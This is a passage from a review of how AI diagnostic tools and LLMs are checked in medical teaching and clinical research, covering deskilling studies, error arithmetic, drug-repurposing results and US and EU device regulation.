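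*Large language models in emergency medicine education* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also describes teachers using LLMs to draft practice cases, play simulated patients and write up feedback. A trainee may never see a certain type of poisoning during a hospital placement, but can practise questioning a simulated patient who has it. An LLM can also supply a list of possible diagnoses for students to criticise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) suggests including plausible diagnoses that don't fit the physiology of the case, so that students must work out which ones are wrong and why.

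An AI error does no harm in an exercise where the student's task is to find it. The same error would mislead a student if it appeared in feedback on image reading, because the student takes the software's mark as the answer.

### Why a learner's own check is weak

A practice session has no confirming test. If the student accepts a wrong mark and the teacher doesn't notice, nothing later corrects it.

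Learners miss many AI errors. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students failed to spot an LLM's wrong answers. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, compared participants' readings before and after AI feedback. Students' accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. Across all participants, accuracy fell by only 4.8 points when the AI was wrong.

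Learners may also become more confident without learning anything. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI result. Some kept their reading but changed their confidence in it, mainly, they said, because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

### Learning something false

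Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish three lasting harms. Learners may pick up wrong habits from AI errors ("mis-skilling"), lose a skill they had ("deskilling"), or never acquire a skill ("never-skilling").

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied 185 second-year medical students who had not yet started clinical training. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Their accuracy improved on average, but it fell for 26 students. It rose for 65 and stayed the same for the other 94.

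Students who got worse and students who improved both rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful, which would fit with automation bias. But the students rated how much the AI had influenced them, not whether it had helped, so a student could correctly answer "a lot" in either case. The study also describes no comparison group, so some students may have changed their ranking because they thought about the case again.

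The study also does not show whether the 26 students learned anything false, because it measured their answers only during the exercise. To show mis-skilling, researchers would have to give the students a similar case weeks later, without AI, and see whether they repeated the mistake.

### Losing a skill once held

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. In late 2021 they introduced software that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how well doctors did on the days without the software with how well they did in the three months before it arrived. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate,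 the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

| | Before AI arrived | After, software off | After, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without the software, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive when it is off.

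The main objection is that the mix of patients changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Statistical adjustment can't fully correct for this, partly because the reason for the examination is unknown for more than a third of the patients. Doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

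The last column of the table strengthens this objection. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, the rate with the software on should have been around 36%, but it was 25.3%, lower than before the software arrived. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Another, suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, is that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

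The fall was also much larger among the five female doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 male doctors, whose rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%. A group that starts with an unusually high rate often drops back towards the average by chance. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. It analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

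| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the software. After its removal, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. This offers limited reassurance because the inexperienced doctors' results are compatible with a final rate anywhere from about 27% to 39%, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

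Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the software. If so, patients would be most at risk in clinics that normally use AI but sometimes have to work without it. Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held steady over three years, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on their study, calls this reassuring. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. A firmer answer would require randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI and then testing both groups without it.

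### Never acquiring the skill

Comparing trainees with their earlier selves can't reveal never-skilling, because a trainee who learns more slowly with AI still improves. Detecting it requires a comparison with trainees who learned without AI, which the Norwegian study lacked. Its inexperienced doctors showed no significant gain over about 17 months. AI may have slowed their learning, or they may have already made their fastest progress.

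In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors trained with and without AI and reported that those trained with it did better in their later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain this.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at two Saudi dental schools. Students had a one-hour lesson on judging the depth of tooth decay on X-rays, either with or without the AI software's coloured marks. The next day, 79 students took a test without AI. The group taught with AI scored an average of 27.7 out of 60, and the other group 27.4.

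Neither group did better than it had before the lesson, so an hour of teaching apparently achieved little with or without AI. The trial therefore provides little evidence about longer use. Both groups sped up by about four minutes. Alkattan and colleagues credit AI training with making students faster because the AI group finished the last test three minutes sooner than the other group, but it was already 2.6 minutes faster before the lesson.

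Training students with AI may have clearer benefits when they practice on more cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, compares two trials with medical students. AI training improved students' recognition of hip fractures after 100 practice cases, but made no significant difference for chest X-rays after 15. The chest X-ray software was also less accurate.

These trials cover far less time than it takes to train a doctor, so the fear of never-skilling is still based mostly on the opinions of teachers and trainees. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 German doctors training for general practice, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. Eleven feared that it could weaken independent thinking, and eight expected to lose factual knowledge. Interviews can't show whether either had happened, and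 doctors interested in AI may have been more willing to take part.

The interviews are more useful as a description of how trainees work. Twelve trainees had noticed false or contradictory information from AI, and three admitted that it had strongly influenced them. Several said that recognising an error depends on what you already know. They also often had nobody to ask. One said that in a hospital you call the senior physician, but in a general practice you are on your own and more inclined to ask AI.

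### Supervising one case

Abdulnour and colleagues propose a supervision method called DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation). According to Hill's slides, *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, the teacher first asks the learner for their own reasoning and the questions they put to the AI. The teacher then asks for evidence for and against the diagnosis, and whether the learner read the sources the AI cited. Next, the learner considers where their reasoning differed from the AI's and which was right. Finally, the teacher explains the medical point and advises on using AI safely.

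Vaishya and Vaish (2026) recommend in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* that the learner always reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A teacher might combine these ideas as follows, using a false alarm on a chest X-ray.

Suppose the software has marked a pneumothorax in a man with chest pain. The line it marked is a skin fold, and a CT scan on the same day showed no pneumothorax. The teacher knows this, but the learner doesn't.

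1. The learner reads the X-ray with the software off and writes down a diagnosis, the features that support it, and how sure they are. This learner writes "no pneumothorax, fairly sure".
2. The teacher shows the software's mark without commenting on it. The learner writes down whether the diagnosis has changed.
3. The learner defends or revises the diagnosis using the image. In a pneumothorax, the lung has pulled away from the chest wall, so no blood vessels should be visible beyond its edge. Here they continue past the line, and the line itself runs on outside the chest. The software's mark doesn't count as evidence.
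4. The learner names a test that would settle the question, such as a CT scan, and says what could happen to the patient if everyone believed the mark. A doctor might, for example, put a tube into a healthy chest.
5. The teacher shows the CT result and goes through the reasoning, including any change of mind.

The teacher should check the learner's reasons as well as the answer. A learner who rejected the mark because "the software always overcalls" was right by luck and may dismiss a real pneumothorax next time. A good follow-up case would show a similar line in a patient whose lung has collapsed.

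Learners who commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice can still follow it when it is wrong. Students in the Hayden study committed first, and 26 of them still did worse after seeing the AI's advice. Deciding first did not raise qualified physicians' average scores either. In teaching, the first answer is useful mainly because it gives the learner practice and shows the teacher what the AI changed.

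A good discussion also doesn't prove that the learner can work alone. Vaishya and Vaish therefore propose regular "AI-off" tests, which they compare to pilots practising manual flying in case the autopilot fails. Their article is an editorial and doesn't test the idea. Researchers could do so by assigning trainees to different kinds of supervision and comparing their unaided diagnoses a year later.

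### Choosing and verifying the cases

A clinician who knows the subject should check the facts, answer and explanation in each case before students see it. An LLM can write the first draft, but it shouldn't be the only source for the answer. Fan and colleagues recommend using hospital-approved sources, checking material against local protocols and keeping a log of what teachers have reviewed. They cite studies in which chatbots left out essential parts of resuscitation guidelines, an error that a beginner would be unlikely to notice. Simulated patients are harder to check because the LLM produces the patient's answers during the exercise. The teacher can give the LLM a fixed set of facts beforehand and read the transcript afterwards.

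The confirmed diagnosis should come from evidence other than the image and the AI, such as a biopsy, a CT scan or the patient's later history. Expert opinion is a weaker substitute. In the dental trial, six experienced dentists rated each X-ray independently and then agreed on an answer. Their individual ratings exactly matched the agreed answer in only 63% to 87% of cases. When they disagreed, they also looked at the marks made by the software used to train one group of students. The dentists made the final decision, but the software may have shifted the answers towards what that group had learned.

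A teaching set of only biopsied patients would contain few ordinary healthy people, since doctors rarely biopsy someone who looks well. The teacher should therefore add normal cases where the patient stayed healthy long enough to make a missed disease unlikely.

The set should also include the AI's mistakes. As Sánchez explains, researchers in the Dratsch experiment on mammograms first showed radiologists ten correct suggestions to make the supposed AI credible. A course that shows only correct outputs would build the same trust by accident. Six of the German trainees asked for teaching with examples of AI errors. The examples should include both false alarms and missed cases, so that learners practise questioning the AI's marks and searching images it left unmarked.

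A teacher could use a set of 40 cases, with ten each of true alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct negatives. Learners should know that the set contains errors, but not which cases are wrong. They should also know that the mix is artificial, because a learner who expected the same proportions in a screening clinic would trust the AI's alarms far too much. Half of the alarms in this set are correct, compared with fewer than one in 20 in the screening example with a prevalence of 1%.

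### Keeping teaching tools away from patients

A tool that is good enough for a supervised lesson may not be safe for patient care, and a maker that offers it only for teaching may not have tested it for anything else. A medical school can limit its own tool to stored cases, block new image uploads and keep it separate from patient records. A "for teaching only" label is a much weaker safeguard because it relies on a busy trainee to obey it.

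None of this stops a trainee from opening a general-purpose chatbot on a phone. The German trainees mostly used AI on their own devices, often through free apps, and most commonly to get ideas about patients whose diagnosis was unclear. Supervision therefore has to include real patients. When a trainee presents a case, the supervisor can ask whether they used AI, what they typed in and what they checked afterwards. The supervisor and trainee should also agree in advance which tools are allowed and that no identifiable patient data goes into the others. Hill warns that if teachers never show how they use AI, trainees will use it badly and in private. Trainees are more likely to answer truthfully if the supervisor asks about AI in every case and doesn't treat using it as an offence.

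## Checking AI output in clinical research

Researchers often use AI on questions that nobody has answered yet, and they then have to produce their own evidence to check its output. A teacher correcting a trainee usually knows the right answer already.

The right check depends on what the AI does. When it labels or selects patient records, such as those of patients whose diagnosis doctors missed, researchers can compare a sample of its labels with the full records. When it searches images or data for a pattern, such as a feature of tumour tissue that is associated with longer survival, they need to look for the same pattern in patients whose data was not used in the search. When it proposes a cause or treatment for a disease, they need to test the proposal in a new experiment or clinical trial.

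### Labelling patient records

*Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on 288 emergency department encounters from one American hospital network. The LLMs had to decide whether doctors had missed an opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis. For the reference answers, two emergency physicians reviewed each record independently and settled any disagreements. They found a missed opportunity in 39 encounters.

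The encounters came from two groups with a raised risk of such errors. The first group was 191 patients who went home and then needed admission to hospital within 72 hours. The second was 97 patients who had moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within 24 hours. The table shows the results for the first group. The number of flagged records is calculated from the published percentages. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a record with a missed diagnosis than to one without, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

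| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Records flagged, of 191 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.7% | 55.9% | 93 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 57.6% | 87 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 69.4% | 65 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 66.5% | 69 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 79.4% | 45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 mini | 42.9% | 82.9% | 38 | 0.65 |

Claude Sonnet 4 flagged more than twice as many records as GPT-5 mini, although all the models received the same instructions and were about equally good at telling the two kinds of record apart. Each model had to answer yes or no, and in effect applied its own cut-off, which nobody had chosen.

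The cut-offs also varied between patient groups. In the intensive care group, five of the six models found a third or fewer of the missed diagnoses. GPT-5 was the best at telling the records apart in that group, with an AUC of 0.82, although it had been among the weakest in the first group.

The physicians found missed diagnoses in 11% of the first group, but a researcher who counted the AI's flags without checking them would report 49% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-5 mini.

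Agreement with physicians is a poor check on a model. Of the six models, GPT-5 mini agreed with physicians best, almost as well as they agreed with each other, but it found only 10 of the 39 missed diagnoses. Most records contain no missed diagnosis, so a model that nearly always answers "no" will usually agree with a physician.

### How false labels distort a result

Many studies compare groups, and false labels make real differences between groups look smaller. If the labelling errors are equally common in both groups:

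measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose doctors miss 10% of diagnoses by day and 20% by night, and a researcher uses Claude Sonnet 4 to identify the records with missed diagnoses. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity as in the first group, it would flag about 48% of the day records and 52% of the night records. The 10-point difference would shrink to about 4 points, and the study would need more than ten times as many records to detect it reliably.

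If the errors are more common in one group, the labels can show a difference between groups that doesn't exist. For example, night staff may write shorter notes, and the model may wrongly flag more of them. If its specificity were 10 percentage points lower at night, the share of records it flags would be 9 points higher at night, even if doctors missed diagnoses equally often by day and by night. A larger study would only make the researcher more confident in this false result.

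Researchers can correct for false labels if physicians review a random sample of the records, both flagged and unflagged, to measure the model's errors:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With Claude Sonnet 4's figures, this turns the 49% back into 11%. But when specificity is low, a small error in it changes the result a lot. If the true specificity were 52%, the formula would give about 2%, and if it were 60%, about 19%. Both specificities are well within the study's margin of error (48% to 63%), so the researcher would need a much larger sample of reviewed records to estimate it more precisely.

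Marks and colleagues recommend using LLMs to choose which records physicians should review, rather than to make the final decision. They estimate that this could cut one physician's reviewing time from 24 to 12.2 hours while finding at least 80% of the missed diagnoses. The estimate is probably optimistic, because they chose the best model and cut-off for each group after seeing the results on the same records.

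### Patterns need new data

The same problem affects any pattern that AI finds by searching. If a team measures 1,000 features of tumour images, none of them related to survival, about 50 will appear to predict survival by chance at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the team tests these 50 again on the same patients, all 50 will pass, because the coincidences that produced them are still in the data. In new patients, only two or three would pass.

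An AI system can try thousands of patterns in an afternoon and report only the best one. Readers can't judge that result unless they know how many patterns the system tried.

*Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) describes SPARK, a system in which an LLM proposed features of tumour tissue and wrote the code to measure them. Some of these features predicted microsatellite status, a genetic property of tumours that affects the choice of treatment. SPARK automatically tested each piece of code on ten small image sections and gave the LLM up to three attempts to fix errors. This test shows that the code runs, but does not check whether the feature also predicts anything in other patients.

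A stronger check is to set some patients' data aside before the search begins. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, used data set aside in this way to test a model that predicts survival from proteins in the blood. The AI system that built the model also proposed a biological mechanism in Alzheimer's disease. Data set aside can confirm that a protein predicts survival, but showing cause and effect requires a laboratory experiment.

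The hidden data should also come from a different place if possible. If the sickest patients in a study all went to one hospital, the AI may have learned to recognise that hospital's scanner. That pattern would hold in hidden data from the same hospitals but fail everywhere else. A team that keeps adjusting its model after looking at the hidden results is in effect searching those data for patterns too.

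### The arithmetic of hypotheses

A tool that selects hypotheses produces false alarms in the same way as a screening test. If 2% of 1,000 candidate hypotheses are true, a tool that picks 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones returns 18 true and 98 false. The table compares this tool with a more specific one and with testing every hypothesis.

| | No tool | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% |
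|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses to test | 1,000 | 116 | 28 |
| True | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| False | 980 | 98 | 10 |
| Tests per true hypothesis | 50 | 6.4 | 1.5 |

The tool with 90% specificity is very useful because it saves 884 tests and misses only 2 true hypotheses. But only about one in six of the hypotheses it selects is true. If each test takes a scientist three weeks, testing the 98 false ones will take more than five and a half years.

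Experiments can also give wrong results. If they confirm 80% of the true hypotheses and 5% of the false ones, about 14 true and 5 false hypotheses will pass, so about a quarter of the confirmed results will be wrong. Repeating the experiment independently for those 19 would remove nearly all the false ones and would add only 19 tests to the first 116.

Most entries in the diagnosis lists that Hirosawa and colleagues studied were also wrong. A physician can reject many of them by rereading the case, but testing a wrong idea about a drug may take weeks in the laboratory.

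### From proposal to laboratory: drugs for leukaemia

Google's Co-Scientist is a set of LLM agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They gave 30 top-ranked candidates to cancer specialists, who chose five for laboratory tests. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells.

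In a second run, the system had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia, and it received no expert feedback. Specialists still chose which three candidates to test, and one of them, a compound called KIRA6, worked.

The paper doesn't show how much of this success is due to the AI. The specialists picked the five drugs, and nobody compared them with the other 25, with five drugs chosen at random, or with five that the specialists would have chosen without AI. Many substances inhibit cancer cells in a dish, so some of those drugs might have worked too.

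The details are also less impressive than the headline results. The dose of KIRA6 needed to inhibit the non-leukaemic control cells was 18 times higher than the dose needed for one type of leukaemia cell, which suggests that it might spare healthy tissue. But two of the other three types of leukaemia cell needed a higher dose than the control cells did, so KIRA6 would probably harm healthy cells before it inhibited those leukaemias.

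Another of the drugs, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a clinical trial of patients who had received many earlier treatments. Co-Scientist therefore suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. Yet a later analysis by the system identified the best group for the drug as frail patients with many earlier treatments, who were much like those in the trial. Gottweis and colleagues present both suggestions as strengths of the system, but they stress that success in cells does not guarantee success in patients. No patient has received any of these drugs as part of the work.

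In a related study of liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver), *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), Co-Scientist suggested three types of drug target and one of the researchers chose two others from the literature. The team tested drugs against all five in miniature livers grown from human cells. Drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring, but those against the researcher's two did not.

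Such a small comparison proves little. If two of the five targets work, assigning the targets at random would put both working ones in the AI's group 30% of the time. The team also tried three drugs against one of the AI's targets but only one against each of the researcher's, which gave that target more chances to succeed.

Outside critics commented on early versions of both projects before the leukaemia results appeared in *Nature*. According to the technology site Futurism, the pathologist Favia Dubyk considered the leukaemia results too vague for any scientist to take seriously. The *Nature* paper names the drugs and gives their effects at each dose, which answers part of this criticism. Steven O'Reilly of the British company Alcyomics said that the liver drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. Google DeepMind (2026) concedes that a handful of papers had linked one of them to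 liver fibrosis, but presents finding it as an achievement. Finding an overlooked drug in the literature can still help patients, but it is a smaller achievement than having a new idea.

Other AI proposals have passed laboratory tests. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and Chang (2025) report that their system proposed ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use, for the dry form of macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. They call it a "novel treatment", but with laboratory results alone it is only a candidate. Rentosertib has got further. Lotz and Wenzel describe it as an AI-generated drug candidate that did well in a mid-stage (phase 2) trial and is approaching the final stage of testing.

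### Has checking become the bottleneck?

Many researchers now argue that AI has made ideas easy to generate and that checking them limits the pace of research. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the biggest question for science funders. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains why checking is harder in medicine than in mathematics. A computer can often check a mathematical solution almost instantly and at negligible cost, so AI can try huge numbers of them. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result may settle only part of the question.

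Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 637 American and British researchers, who said that AI saved them about seven hours a week. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) says that nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These are the researchers' own estimates, and Google sells AI to scientists.

Untested hypotheses are easy to store, so a backlog does no harm as long as laboratories test the best ones first. In the table above, raising the specificity from 90% to 99% cut the number of tests by three-quarters without any new laboratory. Better selection could therefore ease the bottleneck as much as faster experiments.

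There is little evidence so far that AI selects well. Co-Scientist's tournament scores rise the longer it runs, but the system assigns these scores itself. Gottweis and colleagues asked experts to rank the output of four AI systems on 11 research questions, without knowing which system had produced what. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

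A promising idea may also be impossible to test in practice. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) recounts a *Nature* report on Anna Pertl, a doctoral student in Massachusetts who asked the AI system Co-Scientist how to attack a protein that drives many cancers. Overnight it produced 108 strategies, rejected 107 and kept one that surprised her laboratory. When she later asked it to stay within the time and budget of a doctorate, it found no workable hypothesis.

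### Who checks what

No single person can do all the checking, because the errors arise at different stages and call for different knowledge.

| Who | When | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | While using the AI | Has it understood the question, and do its sources support its claims? |
| Domain expert | Before any testing | Is each candidate plausible, new and worth the cost? |
| Statistician | Before the analysis | How many patterns will the AI try, and which data stay hidden? |
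| Ethics committee | Before the study starts | What are the risks to participants, and who will act on unexpected findings? |
| Peer reviewers | Before publication | Do the reported methods support the conclusion? |

Pertl and a colleague spent almost an hour correcting Co-Scientist before it began its search, because it had mistaken their target, the protein clusters, for the drug. Without the correction, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong problem, and someone who knew less about cancer biology might have missed the error.

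The investigator must also open the papers that the AI cites. Lotz and Wenzel report that LLMs with web search now rarely invent references, but that roughly a quarter to a half of their citations are to real papers on the right topic that do not support the claim.

The domain expert should judge the AI's candidate hypotheses without seeing their ranking, because a high rank will make a hypothesis look more convincing. An investigator can shuffle the candidates and mix in some that the AI rejected. If the expert rates the rejected ones just as highly, the ranking has added little. The laboratory should also test a few rejected hypotheses, because otherwise nobody will learn how many true ones the AI rejects.

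The statistician's work has to come first, because a written plan that fixes the main outcome, the hidden data and the number of patients makes it harder to present a chance pattern as a prediction.

An ethics committee may have little to review if a study uses only old data. The committee at Marks's hospital exempted the emergency department study from review because it used past records and did not affect care. Hirosawa and colleagues did not seek review because they used published case reports. Neither reason applies once an AI result can reach a patient or the patient's doctor.

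Peer reviewers see a study too late to fix a bad design, and they almost never repeat the experiments. They can ask the researchers which model and instructions they used and how many candidates they discarded. But Lotz and Wenzel warn that AI-written submissions are overloading reviewers, so this last check may be getting weaker as the number of results to check grows.

### What journals expect of authors

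The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not accept AI as an author, because software can't take responsibility for the accuracy and originality of the work. The human authors are responsible for everything in the paper, including any parts that AI produced. They must say how they used AI, check its output for mistakes and plagiarism, and credit sources. They may not cite AI-generated text as a primary source.

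Disclosing AI use lets readers see where AI errors could have entered, but it doesn't show that anyone looked for them. Marks and colleagues state that Google Gemini and OpenAI Codex helped them write the code for their study, and they offer the code on request so that others can examine it. Lotz and Wenzel used AI to search the literature for their article. They say they read every work they cite and corrected errors such as wrong author names and one-sided summaries.

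Lotz and Wenzel also point out that people can take responsibility only for what they can check. The record of an AI agent's steps is often too long to read, and an LLM's explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. An author who can't follow the analysis should repeat it by another method or ask a colleague who understands it to do so, because signing a form that accepts responsibility won't reveal errors.

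### When a tool flags a participant

Researchers sometimes run an unvalidated tool on people who could still benefit from a diagnosis. If 500 apparently healthy volunteers had brain scans in a study, with the same 1% prevalence, 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity as in the screening example, the tool would flag about five people with the disease and 99 without it. Telling all of them would frighten 99 healthy people and send them for unnecessary tests, but ignoring the flags could deprive the other five of the chance of early treatment.

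The guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (2016) set three conditions for returning individual results from stored biological samples, and these also suit AI flags. A result must be analytically valid, matter to the person's health, and be actionable. A flag from an unvalidated tool fails the first condition, so researchers don't owe participants the flag itself.

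If an AI flags a possible disease that is serious and treatable, researchers owe the participant a competent review of the evidence. A qualified clinician can examine the scan, preferably before seeing the AI's mark. If the clinician also sees something worrying, the team should tell the participant and arrange a proper clinical test. A possible brain bleed needs this review on the same day, whereas a slowly growing abnormality can wait longer. Reviewing 104 scans takes time and money, so the study should budget for it from the start.

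The ethics committee should approve this plan before the first scan, and the consent form should explain it. Participants need to know whether anyone will look for disease, which findings the team will report, and whether they can choose not to hear about them. The form should also say that hearing nothing does not mean they are healthy.

If researchers work with anonymous data, someone outside the team must be able to identify a participant in an emergency, or the consent form must state that the team can't contact anyone. Silent trials, in which hospitals run a tool without showing its output to the treating doctors, raise the same question of how to respond in an emergency, but for patients who are ill at the time.

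An unconfirmed flag should stay in the research files and out of the medical record, where a later doctor may read "possible tumour" as a finding that somebody has checked. The entry can remain there for years, and another research team may extract it as a label for its own study. Once a clinician has examined the participant or a clinical test has confirmed the disease, that result belongs in the record, with a note that the first suspicion came from a research tool. If the test rules the disease out, the record should say so, because the participant may already have told another doctor about the suspicion.

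## How laws and regulators set oversight requirements

Laws rarely contain a general rule that a human must check diagnostic AI. The duties of a maker, hospital or school depend mainly on the tool's intended use (the purpose, users and patients for which the maker offers it) and on how much harm an error could cause. The technology matters less, so the same program can fall under strict rules in a clinic and almost none in a classroom.

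### One program, four uses

A medical school could use a diagnostic AI program on stored cases, a research team could use it in a study, a doctor could ask it for advice about a patient's notes, or a hospital could let it read scans directly.

| Use | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching with stored cases | Normally not a medical device | Normally not a medical device, but high-risk if it grades students |
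| Research | Lighter rules if an established test confirms any diagnosis | Outside the AI Act if research is its only purpose |
| Advice to a doctor, based on notes | Can fall outside device regulation | Usually a medical device and high-risk |
| Reading scans | Medical device | Usually a medical device and high-risk |

Device law normally doesn't apply to a program that its maker offers only for teaching, because a school that practises on stored cases isn't diagnosing anyone. *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, stresses that the maker's advertising counts as well as the label, so a company can't avoid device law by printing "for teaching only" on a product it promotes to clinics. But if a trainee uses a genuine teaching tool on a patient, the maker's intended use hasn't changed, and device law does little to protect that patient.

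Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, and education is one of the areas it covers, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The annex includes software that evaluates what students have learned. A teaching tool could therefore become high-risk if a school used it to mark an examination, though not if it only explained cases.

The EU AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", according to the text of Article 2(6) reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A program that a university builds only to search tissue images for patterns is therefore exempt. A commercial chatbot is not exempt just because a scientist uses it, since under Recital 25 any other system used in research stays subject to the Act. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product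 reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Neither exemption removes the need for ethical review or data protection.

American rules on investigational devices exempt many diagnostic studies from most requirements. To qualify, among other conditions, the test must be non-invasive, and researchers must not use it to diagnose anyone without confirming the result by an established method.

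The United States and the European Union differ most in how they regulate programs that advise doctors. In the United States, these programs can be exempt from device regulation, partly because the doctor can check their reasoning. In the European Union, they are usually regulated as devices, and their makers must design them so that people can oversee them.

### The four American criteria

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

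1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
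4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA interprets the criteria. This guidance is not binding, but it shows makers when the agency intends to act. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026, without first asking for public comment, and reissued it on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the reissued text, lists only a minor correction, which deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

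The first criterion rules out all software that analyses medical images. The FDA counts a picture taken for a non-medical purpose as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical one, such as checking an ordinary phone photograph of a mole for cancer. The criterion also rules out software that analyses patterns, which include repeated measurements such as a stream of readings from a glucose monitor or the trace from a heart recording. A single blood glucose result is medical information rather than a pattern.

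Software can pass this test if it works only from a radiologist's written findings, but not if it also analyses the scan. Similarly, a commercial product like the tool in the Mexican colonoscopy study would be a device if it analysed the images, but might not be if it used only physicians' descriptions. The study's paper doesn't make clear which of these ChatGPT 5.1 worked from.

Under the third criterion, the user must be a health professional, so software that advises patients directly still counts as a device. The FDA also expects the software to offer options, such as a ranked list of treatments, rather than direct the professional's judgement.

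### When the software gives only one answer

In 2022, the FDA treated software that gave a single answer as a device. It still holds that a specific diagnostic output fails the third criterion for non-device software. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends not to enforce the device requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion.

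One of its examples, which closely resembles the program in the table, is software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The software may give just one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A professional must be able to review, revise and finalise the answer.

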